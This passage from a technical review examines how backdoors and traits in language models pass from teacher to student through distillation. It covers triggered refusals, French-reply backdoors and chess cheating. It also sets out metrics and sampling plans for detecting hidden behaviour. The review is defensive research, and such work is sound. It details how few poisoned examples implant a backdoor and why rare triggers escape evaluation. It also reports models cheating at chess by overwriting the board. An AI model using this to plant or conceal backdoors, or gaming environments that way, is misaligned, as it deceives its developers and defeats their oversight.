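De Muri and colleagues used only logit-based distillation, but Mansurov and colleagues compared it with text-based distillation, using the same prompts for both. Their teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, learned to refuse requests that contained the trigger, and did so at least 98.5% of the time. Each teacher had two students, one of its own size and one smaller. The students trained on data that didn't demonstrate the backdoor, either 3,000 lists of numbers or 3,000 answers to questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset.

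The researchers tried four triggers: the rare string "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a set of common words chosen in a similar way to De Muri and colleagues'. Averaged over all triggers and students, the refusal rate on triggered prompts was 1.72% after text-based distillation, slightly below the base models' 2.19%. After logit-based distillation it was 20.47%. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a Gemma-4B student with the common-word trigger. That student refused only 4.0% of the same requests without the trigger, so the behaviour was still conditional, although the researchers did not test whether other unusual insertions would also cause refusals.

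Averaging the published logit-based results by trigger shows how much the distillation data matter.

| Trigger | Refusals after training on number lists | Refusals after training on Dolly answers |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| 86465 | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| 19152 | 11.8% | 23.1% |
| Common words | 5.0% | 57.5% |

The common-word trigger transferred best through ordinary language and worst through number lists, where the two numerical triggers did best. The first-order argument would predict this, since transfer should be stronger when the distillation prompts resemble the triggered ones. However, the numerical triggers' lead depends heavily on one Gemma student with a rate of 35.0%, and each figure comes from a single training run per student.

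Results differ on whether rare triggers survive distillation. In De Muri and colleagues' test, the student of a teacher with the trigger "BadMagic" gave harmful answers only 0.7% of the time, whereas Mansurov and colleagues' Gemma-4B student refused 41.5% of requests containing the same string. One likely reason is that the first teacher's backdoor worked only 23.3% of the time, while the second's worked 100% of the time. The behaviours also differ. A model with safety training already refuses some requests, so distillation only has to make it refuse more, whereas answering harmful requests goes against that training. Developers therefore can't assume that a rare trigger will disappear in logit-based distillation.

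Some of the inherited refusals would be hard to recognise as a backdoor. The students rarely repeated the teacher's fixed sentence, and an exact-match score missed all their refusals. The Qwen3-1.7B students gave the trigger as the reason in 14 of 60 refusals. One declined to write a database query, saying that "BadMagic" was not valid syntax, which a user could easily mistake for a sensible objection.

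Mansurov and colleagues' probability measurements cast some doubt on their conclusion that text did not transmit the backdoor at all. On triggered prompts, the Qwen3-1.7B base model assigned the tokens of the teacher's refusal a geometric mean probability of about 0.7%. This rose to about 11% after text-based distillation on Dolly answers, though the student still did not refuse. After logit-based distillation, it was about 35%. But the researchers did not report the students' probabilities without the trigger, so the increase could be general and unrelated to the backdoor.

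### Benchmark knowledge as a comparison

Mansurov and colleagues used the same four combinations of method and data to test a trait with no trigger. They fine-tuned teachers on multiple-choice science questions from one of two benchmarks, GPQA or ARC-Challenge, then measured whether distillation on unrelated data improved students' scores on that benchmark. They report that benchmark knowledge transferred in all four combinations, unlike the refusals.

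The GPQA results are weak evidence for this. The test has 198 questions with four options each, and the base models scored between 24.2% and 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At this level, a single score has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. The largest improvement was 6.57 points, or 13 questions.

The apparent effect is smaller still when measured against students of a clean teacher, a comparison available only for Qwen3-0.6B. The students of the GPQA-trained teacher were ahead by 3 and 2 questions after training on number lists, and by 10 and 8 after training on Dolly answers. If the errors were independent, a gap of ten questions would be about 1.1 standard errors. The two students answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty could be smaller, but calculating it requires knowing which answers changed. Scores rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons with base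 models, which is suggestive, but those comparisons share teachers and questions, and number lists from a clean teacher also raised the score by 2 points.

ARC-Challenge gives better evidence because it has 1,172 test questions, none of which the teachers had trained on. The clean-teacher comparison again covers only Qwen3-0.6B.

| Distillation | Clean teacher's student | ARC-trained teacher's student | Difference |
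|---|---|---|---|
| Text, number lists | 47.44% | 56.31% | 8.87 points |
| Logits, number lists | 51.96% | 55.46% | 3.50 points |
| Text, Dolly answers | 49.23% | 57.25% | 8.02 points |
| Logits, Dolly answers | 48.98% | 56.66% | 7.68 points |

Each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so three of the four are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But the researchers trained each student only once, so we don't know how much the differences would vary between training runs. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, which Mansurov and colleagues attribute to their high starting scores. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had no improvement to pass on, because its score fell slightly after training on ARC, from 89.42% to 88.57%.

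It is also unclear whether the Qwen student learned any science. Its teacher had practised answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the benchmark used the same format. The student might instead have become better at choosing between letters, which the clean student's teacher had never practised. Either way, the student learned something that helped on the benchmark from text that contained no benchmark questions.

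Differences in scoring may partly explain the contrast with the backdoor. The researchers scored the benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so a small shift could turn a wrong answer into a right one. For the backdoor, they counted written refusals, so the same shift could leave the refusal rate at zero if it was too small to overcome the student's strong tendency to answer.

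### A backdoor carried by number lists

Dubiński and colleagues found much stronger transfer through number lists with their French backdoor. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher on French answers to 226 prompts with female names, and on English answers to 226 prompts with male names and 2,057 with no name. They repeated the whole experiment three times with separate teachers. On average, the teachers replied in French to 95.5% of prompts with female names and to none of the others.

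Each teacher then continued lists of numbers for 200,000 prompts. The researchers discarded lists that the base model would have written identically. They kept the half of the rest that were most probable under the teacher relative to the base model, leaving about 90,000. The students started from the same base model and learned to match the teacher's probabilities on these lists, considering only tokens that occur in number lists. This training included neither the names nor any French.

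After 16 passes through the data, the students replied in French to an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none of those with male names or no name. The rates in the three runs were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. The students also replied in French to 20.2% of prompts with female names that were not in the teacher's training data, so they had learned something about female names in general.

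A second version used only the teacher's text. It required 4.5 million number lists, and the student first replied in French after training on about 3.4 million of them. The share of French replies to female names reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training, with no French replies to the other prompts. The result shows that text can carry a backdoor, but it gives only a rough idea of how well, because it comes from a single run and the rate was still changing considerably.

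The researchers also measured the tendency to reply in French before it became visible. Let $\ell(x)$ be the log-probability of a French answer to prompt $x$ minus that of an English answer. The margin gap is

$$m = \text{average of } \ell(x) \text{ for female names} - \text{average of } \ell(x) \text{ for male names}.$$

The gap averaged 42.1 in the teachers and 12.0 in the students. Students with gaps of 10.0 and 10.5 replied in French about 16% of the time, and the student with a gap of 15.6 did so 38.8% of the time. In some other training runs, the gap grew even though the student never wrote in French. A tester with access to the student's probabilities should therefore measure the gap as well as the behaviour rate. The gap subtracts the effect on prompts without the trigger, a comparison missing from Mansurov and colleagues' probability results.

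### Skills and cheating

The same study tested three other traits, none of which needed a trigger. For the first, the researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in a list of words. They then trained a student on the text of 11,000 of this teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after removing any mention of spelling or counting. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, which combine information from different positions in the text, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

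The base model could not have learned the second skill before. The researchers built a small neural network with random weights and trained a teacher to predict its four outputs from its four inputs. The teacher's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.92, meaning that they explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text reached 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula, so it seems to have learned part of the network's non-linear behaviour. This was the best result from three random networks, and on the other two the student did slightly worse than the linear formula. A student trained on text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but its $R^2$ was 0.00.

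For the third trait, the researchers used a chess environment in which the model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They used a steering vector to make Qwen3.6-27B cheat in nearly every game, then trained three students on its probabilities for 100,000 number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. Students of an unsteered teacher and of teachers with random steering vectors did so in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone does not explain the increase. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least half of them.

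These results partly support Mansurov and colleagues' view that a trait without a trigger transfers more easily. Letter counting improved after the student read 11,000 answers, and Blank and colleagues transferred animal preferences with 10,000 number lists, whereas the French backdoor needed millions of lists when the student saw only text. But the letter-counting model already had some of the skill, and ordinary answers may carry more information than numbers. A trait without a trigger can also fail to transfer, since the random network's skill did not pass through text at all.

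### Why the results differ

Mansurov et al. and Dubiński et al. agree that a backdoor can pass through a teacher's probabilities, even on number lists, but they disagree about text. The table compares their experiments on number lists.

| | Mansurov and colleagues | Dubiński and colleagues, probabilities | Dubiński and colleagues, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 3,000, read 3 times | About 90,000, read 16 times | 4.5 million |
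| Trigger | A fixed string or common words | Any female name | Any female name |
| Change to the teacher | Training of all weights | Low-rank training of attention layers | One steering vector |
| Change to the student | Training of all weights | Low-rank training of attention layers | Rank-1 training of all layers |
| Behaviour rate with trigger | 2.1% from text, 9.9% from probabilities | 23.5% | 17.0% at best, 8.5% at the end |

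The amount of data is the most obvious explanation. Mansurov and colleagues' students processed 9,000 examples, counting repeats. In the French experiment, the student trained on text had processed nearly 380 times as many when it first replied in French. If refusals transfer equally slowly, Mansurov and colleagues stopped training long before any could have appeared.

The type of trigger could also matter. A language model already distinguishes female names from male ones, so a student may only need to connect that distinction with replying in French. For an arbitrary number such as 86465, it has to learn both the condition and the response. This explanation fits the students' success with new names, but not De Muri and colleagues' experiments, where French replies transferred cleanly even though the trigger was an arbitrary combination of words. However, those students learned from probabilities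 and saw the individual words in their training prompts.

How the teacher acquired its backdoor may matter just as much. In the text version of the French experiment, the researchers added the same steering vector to every prompt, including the requests for numbers, so the full change to the teacher could affect every list it wrote. A teacher trained to refuse only after a trigger may hardly change the text it writes without the trigger, as the first-order argument suggested. Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning also suggests that a single vector should be particularly easy to pass on.

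The effect of the students' training settings is harder to interpret. In the French experiment with probabilities, French replies stayed at or below 1.0% when low-rank training at rank 8 covered both attention and other layers, and a student trained at rank 32 did no better. Training all the weights might therefore have prevented transfer in Mansurov and colleagues' text experiments. Yet their number-list students inherited some refusals from probabilities when all their weights were trained. De Muri and colleagues also found little difference for harmful answers. The triggered rate was 23.9% with full training and between 17.9% and 25.1% with low-rank training at ranks 8 to 64. The settings seem to matter more when the training prompts have nothing in common with the trigger.

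The agent study by Dang and colleagues is another negative result for text, since the students did not inherit the triggered behaviour. Poor learning by the teacher could explain this for the weakest of the three teachers, which acted destructively in 18.4% of triggered trials and 6.0% of others. That explanation is less convincing for the strongest teacher, whose rates were 64.4% and 7.4% and whose student also inherited nothing. Each student trained on a few hundred plans, so a shortage of data could also explain the result.

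The negative results for text are reassuring about a real student only if its distillation set was similarly small. A commercial set may contain millions of answers, and nobody appears to have tested a rare-string backdoor at that scale.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would use the same method to train two teachers from the same base model to reply in French after a trigger. The trigger would be a rare string for one teacher and a female name for the other, and the two backdoors would be equally effective. Each teacher would write several million number lists. Separate students would then train on these lists, some updating all their weights and others using low-rank training of the attention layers, with at least three runs per condition. The researchers would measure the margin gap and the rate of French replies throughout.

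If the amount of data is what matters, the gap should grow in every condition and French replies should eventually follow. If the type of trigger matters, only the students of the name-triggered teacher should change. If the training settings matter, the gap should grow only in students with low-rank training. Repeating the comparison with teachers that use a steering vector would show whether the text result depended on that method.

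A much smaller first step would be to repeat the French experiment with 3,000 lists and three passes. If the students still replied in French to female names, the amount of data could not explain the disagreement. If they did not, the amount of data would remain the leading explanation, but only the larger experiment could show whether more text would have produced the refusals.

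## Separating what the student inherited from what it learned from the data

A high refusal rate on "tq" could mean that the student inherited its teacher's backdoor, reacts to any odd string, or learned the rule from triggered prompts in the distillation set. Most of the experiments above used distillation sets with few or no triggered prompts. Sumit and colleagues deliberately included them, then trained comparison students to measure how much the teacher had contributed.

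A student that reacts to any odd string will turn away users who make typing errors. If the stored answers are enough to teach the rule, replacing the teacher will not help unless the developer also replaces those answers.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used three pairs of models: Qwen2.5 (a 3B teacher and a 0.5B student), Llama 3.2 (3B and 1B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 1B). They fine-tuned each teacher on 2,000 instructions, 200 of which contained "tq" and were answered with a fixed refusal. In one version, "tq" appeared at a random word boundary, and in the other, at the end of the instruction. They trained three teachers per version in each family, 18 in all.

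Each teacher then answered 3,000 new prompts, 150 of which contained "tq" in the same kind of position. The distilled student trained on these answers and on the teacher's probabilities. There were two kinds of comparison student:

- The no-teacher student trained on the same prompts, with human-written answers to the 2,850 ordinary ones and the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered ones.
- The text-only student trained on the teacher's answers but not its probabilities.

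The researchers tested the models on eight versions of each of 120 further instructions. One version contained "tq", one had no added string, and six contained control strings, the wrong letter pairs "zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq". Every model answered each version eight times.

### Selectivity

Let $A$ be the refusal rate with the exact trigger and $C_j$ the rate with control string $j$. The selectivity is

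$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j.$$

A model that refuses only on "tq" has a selectivity of 1, and one that refuses equally often on every odd string has a selectivity of 0. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed a correction that subtracts a clean model's rate instead, but a backdoored model that refuses on every odd string would still score highly under this correction.

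The Qwen teachers trained with "tq" at random positions have $S = 0.963 - 0.514 = 0.45$, and their students have $S = 0.161 - 0.186 = -0.03$. The table gives the averages for all three families, with the teacher's figure before the arrow and the distilled student's after it.

| Family and position of "tq" | Refusals with "tq" | Refusals with control strings | Refusals with no string | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
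| Qwen, random | 96.3% → 16.1% | 51.4% → 18.6% | 2.2% → 12.0% | 0.45 → −0.03 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% → 47.4% | 38.3% → 28.4% | 0.8% → 8.1% | 0.61 → 0.19 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% → 79.2% | 14.1% → 25.5% | 0.2% → 5.8% | 0.86 → 0.54 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% → 95.0% | 99.0% → 43.7% | 0.3% → 4.5% | 0.00 → 0.51 |
| Llama, end | 100.0% → 96.9% | 70.6% → 5.8% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.29 → 0.91 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% → 97.4% | 13.1% → 16.9% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 0.87 → 0.80 |

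With random positions, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The change in $S$ is the change in the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the change in the average control rate, so $S$ can fall because the backdoor failed to transfer or because it became broader. In Qwen, the rate with "tq" fell by 80 points, and the student refused no more often on "tq" than on the wrong strings, so the backdoor failed to transfer. In Gemma, the rate with "tq" fell by only 21 points while the control rate rose by 11, so the backdoor transferred and became broader. About half of the rise in the control rate reflects a general increase in refusals, since the student also refused 6 points more often with no string.

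With "tq" at the end, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers, but this did not make them safe. The Qwen students still refused on "tq" 95% of the time and on wrong strings 44% of the time. Their teachers had a selectivity close to zero because they refused on practically any two-letter ending. The Qwen students that hardly reacted to "tq" in the random version also had a selectivity close to zero. A tester should therefore always report the separate rates alongside $S$.

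### Choosing the control strings

Selectivity also depends on which wrong strings the tester tries. Sumit and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with a whole sentence as the trigger, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." Three of the control sentences concerned other circumstances, such as the weather or the available meeting rooms, and the other three concerned the reply, for example by asking for a clear explanation. The teachers' selectivity was 0.17 when measured against the sentences about circumstances, which would suggest they were almost indiscriminate, but 0.93 against the sentences about the reply, which would suggest they were very precise.

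The two-letter controls were all quite unlike the trigger, and the researchers did not test near-misses such as "TQ". Other work suggests that testing near-misses matters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned small classifiers, without a teacher, to react to "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. A Qwen classifier also reacted to 96% of other RFC references, but to only 17% of similar citations of other standards. A Llama classifier reacted to 90% of phrases that began with "per" and to 5% of the rest. The two models had learned different rules from the same trigger, and tests using only random letters would not have revealed either rule.

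Models do not always generalise this way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how often a backdoored model behaved normally when a prompt contained a similar-looking but wrong trigger. This near-trigger accuracy stayed high in the fine-tuning experiments. A tester should try both near-misses and unrelated strings, because nobody can tell in advance which rule a student has learned.

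### Students trained without the teacher

The table compares the selectivity of the three kinds of student. A dash means that the researchers did not train that student.

| Family and position of "tq" | No teacher | Text only | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.01 | – | −0.03 |
| Llama, random | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, random | 0.10 | – | 0.54 |
| Qwen, end | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
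| Llama, end | 0.89 | – | 0.91 |
| Gemma, end | 0.77 | – | 0.80 |

When "tq" came at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without the teacher. The 150 triggered examples alone made them refuse on "tq" about 90% of the time. The distilled Llama students also showed little sign of copying their teachers' rule. The three teachers had selectivities of 0.09, 0.19 and 0.61, yet all nine of their students fell between 0.89 and 0.93.

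The researchers supplied the refusals for the no-teacher students, and the result shows that refusals in the distillation set are sufficient for a student to learn the rule, whoever wrote them. In distillation, however, those refusals exist only because the teacher has a backdoor, so the teacher is still a source of harm. A clean teacher would have answered the 150 triggered prompts normally, leaving the student with no rule to learn.

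A student can learn a backdoor from the training data even when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues added triggered images that the clean teacher already misclassified. In most versions of the test, the student put over 90% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class. When they used ordinary triggered images with false labels instead, the backdoor weakened as training relied more on the clean teacher's probabilities.

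The teacher mattered more when "tq" appeared at random positions. Compared with the no-teacher students, distillation raised selectivity by 0.16 in Llama and 0.44 in Gemma, and the increase was clear for every teacher. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a string at the end always has the same surroundings, so 150 examples give a consistent signal, while a string inside the instruction appears in 150 different contexts. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

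The Qwen student needed the teacher even when "tq" came at the end. The text-only student closed 77% of the gap in selectivity between the no-teacher and distilled students. The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusals to the triggered prompts, so the improvement must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers, which contained no trigger.

One explanation is that the teacher's writing is easier for the student to imitate than human writing. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers, which may have left the student more capacity for learning the triggered examples. If so, the teacher helped by writing easy text rather than by passing on its own association with "tq". The ordinary answers could also contain traces of the backdoor, as in subliminal learning. But the teachers and students did not share a base model,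 and students that saw no triggered prompts showed no selectivity, so the first explanation is better supported.

Researchers could settle this by training a Qwen student on the same 150 refusals and a clean teacher's answers to the ordinary prompts. If the student's selectivity reached about 0.40, the backdoored teacher's text would have contributed nothing beyond an easy style. Sumit and colleagues propose a similar test, rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style, but have not run it.

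They also describe the teacher's probabilities as sharpening the backdoor, which seems too precise a description because the probabilities also made the student twice as likely to refuse on the wrong strings. The text-only Qwen student refused on "tq" 62% of the time, and its selectivity of 0.40 implies a refusal rate of about 22% on the control strings. Adding the probabilities raised these rates to 95% and 44%.

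### Where the trigger works

Earlier work on fine-tuning had shown that moving a trigger can hide a backdoor. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained a small model to judge the sentiment of reviews, with a backdoor triggered by the phrase "tell me seriously". The backdoor worked 99.2% of the time when the phrase was at the end in both training and testing, but 35.2% of the time when they moved it to a random position for the test.

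*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports almost the opposite for models backdoored to answer harmful requests. The trigger's position had little effect, and other words also activated the backdoor. A tester therefore cannot assume that a trigger works everywhere, or that it works only where it appeared in training.

The same disagreement can arise between a teacher and its student. Sumit and colleagues found that the three Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of instructions with "tq" in the middle. Their distilled students refused 85% to 88% of instructions with "tq" at the end, but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. A tester who tried only the middle position would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

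The no-teacher Gemma students had the same restriction, refusing 11% to 12% of instructions with "tq" in the middle and 77% to 79% of those with it at the end. The restriction on where the backdoor worked therefore came from the students' training examples, not the teacher.

Testing only the positions in the distillation set is still too narrow. Llama students trained with "tq" at random positions refused 46% of the time with it in the middle and 76% with it at the end. Small differences in format can also matter. For the position tests, the researchers inserted the trigger in one standard format, and the refusal rate for students trained and tested with "tq" at the end was about 10 to 12 percentage points lower than in the main test. Differences in punctuation are a likely cause. A tester should copy the format of the triggered prompts exactly, then vary it.

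### How many triggered prompts the student needs

The researchers also varied the number of triggered prompts in the Qwen students' distillation set, keeping its total size at 3,000. Each cell gives the refusal rate with the exact trigger, then the average rate with the control strings.

| Triggered prompts | "tq" at the end | "tq" at random positions | Sentence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0.2% / 0.1% | 2.4% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
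| 60 (2%) | 7.0% / 6.3% | 7.2% / 7.9% | 32.8% / 20.0% |
| 150 (5%) | 95.0% / 43.7% | 16.1% / 18.6% | 96.0% / 56.1% |
| 300 (10%) | 97.9% / 44.4% | 34.9% / 34.3% | 98.7% / 60.8% |

With "tq" at the end, the backdoor appeared abruptly between 60 and 150 triggered prompts. Doubling the number to 300 barely changed either rate, so more examples did not teach the student to ignore the wrong strings.

When "tq" appeared at random positions, the student's refusal rate on prompts containing it rose steadily to 34.9%. The control rate rose just as quickly, so the student was refusing more often in general and never learned to recognise "tq". Without the control, the rise would have looked like a backdoor getting stronger.

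With no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in all three families. However, De Muri and colleagues showed that triggers made of common words can transfer even when the full trigger never appears.

The number of triggered prompts and their share of the data changed together, so the results do not show which one matters. Souly and colleagues separated the two in ordinary fine-tuning. When they increased the clean data for a Llama 8B model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, a given number of poisoned examples remained about as effective. If distillation works the same way, which nobody appears to have tested, 150 triggered prompts could be enough in a set of three million (0.005% of the data).

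The threshold will not carry over to other models or tasks. In Lelle's experiments, the backdoor in a 1.5B model went from rarely working to nearly always working as the number of poisoned examples rose from about 15 to 25, while in a 7B model it worked 58% of the time with only five. Those models only had to learn to write a one-word label, which is much easier than learning to refuse ordinary requests. Finding only a few triggered prompts in a distillation set is therefore not enough to conclude that the student has no backdoor.

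### An order for the comparisons

The tester can begin with comparisons that only require running the models, and train further students only if the earlier results justify the cost.

| Comparison | If the rates differ | If the rates are similar |
|---|---|---|
| Student with the trigger and with no string, at several positions | The string affects the student | There is no sign of the backdoor at those positions |
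| Student with the trigger and with control strings | The student distinguishes the trigger from those strings | The student reacts to odd strings in general, or to none |
| Teacher and student on the same prompts | Distillation changed the strength or the condition of the behaviour | The student may have inherited the behaviour or learned it from the data |
| Distilled and no-teacher students | The teacher contributed more than the triggered examples | The triggered examples are enough |
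| Text-only and no-teacher students | The teacher's ordinary answers helped | The teacher's ordinary answers added little |
| Distilled and text-only students | The teacher's probabilities contributed | The teacher's text is enough |

The last three comparisons require the developer to know which prompts contain the trigger. If a search of the distillation set finds none, the student cannot have learned the rule from complete triggered examples. The no-teacher student also needs answers from another source, and a difference in the style of those answers can affect the result, as it did for the Qwen students.

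A broad behaviour has no trigger to vary, so the equivalent is to change only the teacher. *Imprinting* did this by training students on different teachers' answers to the same questions.

Each of these comparisons needs more than one student. Three students of one Qwen teacher had selectivities of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.66, although they differed only in which prompts contained "tq" and in the order of training.

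### Limits of the evidence

The main results cover one rare string and one English refusal, with teachers of at most 4B parameters and students of at most 1B. The model families differ in student size, compression and original training, so the experiments cannot show why only the Qwen student needed the teacher. The Qwen student's small size is one possible reason.

Results may also depend on how the developer trains the student. With one Llama teacher and one run per condition, full training of a 1B student gave a selectivity of 0.16, while low-rank training gave −0.01. A 3B student with low-rank training scored −0.04. These are too few runs to tell whether a larger student would be safer.

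Scoring only the exact refusal could also miss some transfer. Ignoring case, spacing and punctuation changed no result by more than 0.002, but this looser scoring would still miss a reworded refusal. The near-zero rates for students with no triggered prompts therefore show only that those students rarely gave the fixed refusal.

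## Working out what ordinary evaluations can and cannot see

The comparisons in the previous section start from a suspected trigger. A developer who doesn't suspect one has to rely on benchmarks, content filters and a sample of ordinary prompts. These can miss unwanted behaviour for several reasons. The prompts may never fall within the behaviour's scope. The student may misbehave, but the scoring rule may count its answer as normal. Or the developer may have tested the teacher, whose behaviour differs from the student's. Running more prompts solves only the first problem.

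### Reaching the affected task

The following example is illustrative, although its numbers come from the Gibble experiments. Suppose that users ask a student for 1,616 tasks equally often, and that it advertises in 76.9% of its product-review summaries and never on any other task. A random prompt then produces an advertisement about once in 2,100 attempts. The chance of seeing at least one advertisement in $n$ random prompts is

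$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.769}{1616}\right)^n.$$

This is about 21% for 500 prompts. A tester who instead runs $m$ prompts on every task finds the advertisement with probability $1 - 0.231^m$.

| Total prompts | Chosen at random | Same number on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21% | – |
| 1,616 | 54% | 76.9% (one each) |
| 3,232 | 79% | 94.7% (two each) |
| 4,848 | 90% | 98.8% (three each) |

Random sampling does worse because it covers the tasks unevenly. With 4,848 random prompts, there is a 5% chance that none is a product review, which accounts for half of that plan's failures. Random sampling would need about 9,200 prompts to reach a 98.8% chance of detection. For a broad behaviour, a few random prompts are enough. The broad Gibble student advertised in 33.4% of its answers on unseen tasks, so ten random prompts would reveal it 98% of the time.

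The three-prompt plan depends on the behaviour being frequent within its task. If the student advertised in only 10% of product-review summaries, three prompts per task would give a 27% chance of finding the behaviour. A 95% chance would take 29 prompts per task, or nearly 47,000 in all. The tasks also have to be divided finely enough. Suppose the student advertises only when summarising kitchenware reviews, at the original rate of 76.9%, and one in twenty product reviews is about kitchenware. Three prompts per task would then give only an 11% chance of finding the behaviour.

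Testing so many tasks also produces false alarms. Searching for an invented brand name produces almost none, but most behaviours have no such marker. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of normal answers, 4,848 prompts will produce about 48 false alarms and only two or three real advertisements. Running ten more prompts on each flagged task would separate the real advertisements from the false alarms. Product reviews should produce about eight more flagged answers, and nearly all the other tasks at most one.

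### What a result of zero means

If 500 prompts produce no advertisement, the $3/n$ rule used earlier for a teacher's answers puts the true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts of the same kind. If all 500 were product-review prompts, this result would almost rule out the scoped Gibble behaviour. If they were spread over all 1,616 tasks, it would be only weak evidence against the behaviour, because the student's average rate across those tasks is only 0.05%. It would be compatible even with a dozen tasks as badly affected as product reviews.

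Covering every task does not help with a rare trigger. Suppose that "tq" occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, and that the student refuses 95% of the requests containing it. The 4,848 prompts would then have about a 0.5% chance of producing at least one triggered refusal. Raising that chance to 95% would take more than three million prompts.

Deliberately inserting strings works only if the tester can guess the form of the trigger. There are 676 pairs of lower-case letters, so someone who suspected a pair could try them all. But there are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, the length of "BadMagic", even without counting capitals. A tester who tried the right string could still miss the backdoor by putting it in the wrong position.

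An imprecise backdoor is much easier to find. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, where the trigger was "tq" at the end of a request, the distilled Qwen students refused 44% of requests that ended in a wrong letter pair, and even the more selective Llama students refused 5.8%. If other pairs have a similar effect, adding random pairs to 50 ordinary requests would produce at least one refusal from the Llama students about 95% of the time. Those students almost never refused the same requests without a string, so one refusal would be worth investigating. This check needs few enough requests to run on any student, but a negative result would not rule out triggers made of common words or based on meaning.

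### Estimating behaviours too rare to count

When a behaviour is much rarer than one in $n$, a tester who runs $n$ prompts will nearly always see no instances of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the tester cannot tell from this result whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with a finer measure, a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response to that prompt shows the behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many responses or, for one specific output, calculate it from the model's token probabilities. The probability can be above zero even if no sampled response shows the behaviour.

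Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\, n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 100 exceeds 0.0001 and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.001. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by 0.75. Two more such steps bring it to 3.89, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.02. Among 100,000 prompts, the tester should therefore expect the worst to produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although no prompt in the test came close to that.

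Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. Underestimates matter because they give the developer false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts.

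The method assumes that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same distribution, and the researchers checked it only up to deployments a thousand times larger than the test. It also suits some behaviours better than others. A general willingness to give dangerous advice probably varies gradually from prompt to prompt, so the worst prompts in a test help predict worse ones outside it, but a scoped behaviour may have a sharp boundary. In the illustrative Gibble example, 500 random prompts have only a 27% chance of including a product review. If there is no review, the ten highest probabilities all come from tasks on which the student doesn't advertise, and the fitted curve describes those tasks. A trigger absent from the test would cause the same problem. Jones and colleagues did not study implanted behaviours, so this is an inference from how the method works.

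### Benchmarks and general detectors

Even with the right prompts, an evaluation will miss misbehaviour that doesn't affect the score. Chaudhari and colleagues gave their clean and poisoned models 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, covering five subjects, including electrical engineering and logical fallacies. The poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones, which is unsurprising because an advertisement after a correct answer need not lower the score. In the scoped version, the test could not have revealed the advertising under any scoring rule, because none of the five subjects involves summarising product reviews. MMLU is still useful for checking whether distillation has damaged a student's general knowledge.

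The researchers also ran several automatic detectors on the doctored examples intended for the teacher's training set. They did not run them on the student's answers, so the results apply to a student only if its advertisements resemble those examples.

| Detector | Quantity measured | Doctored examples | Clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable a language model finds the text | 7.8 | 14.1 |
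| Toxicity | Share of toxic answers | 0% | 0% |
| Regard | Share of negative answers | 32.9% | 61.4% |
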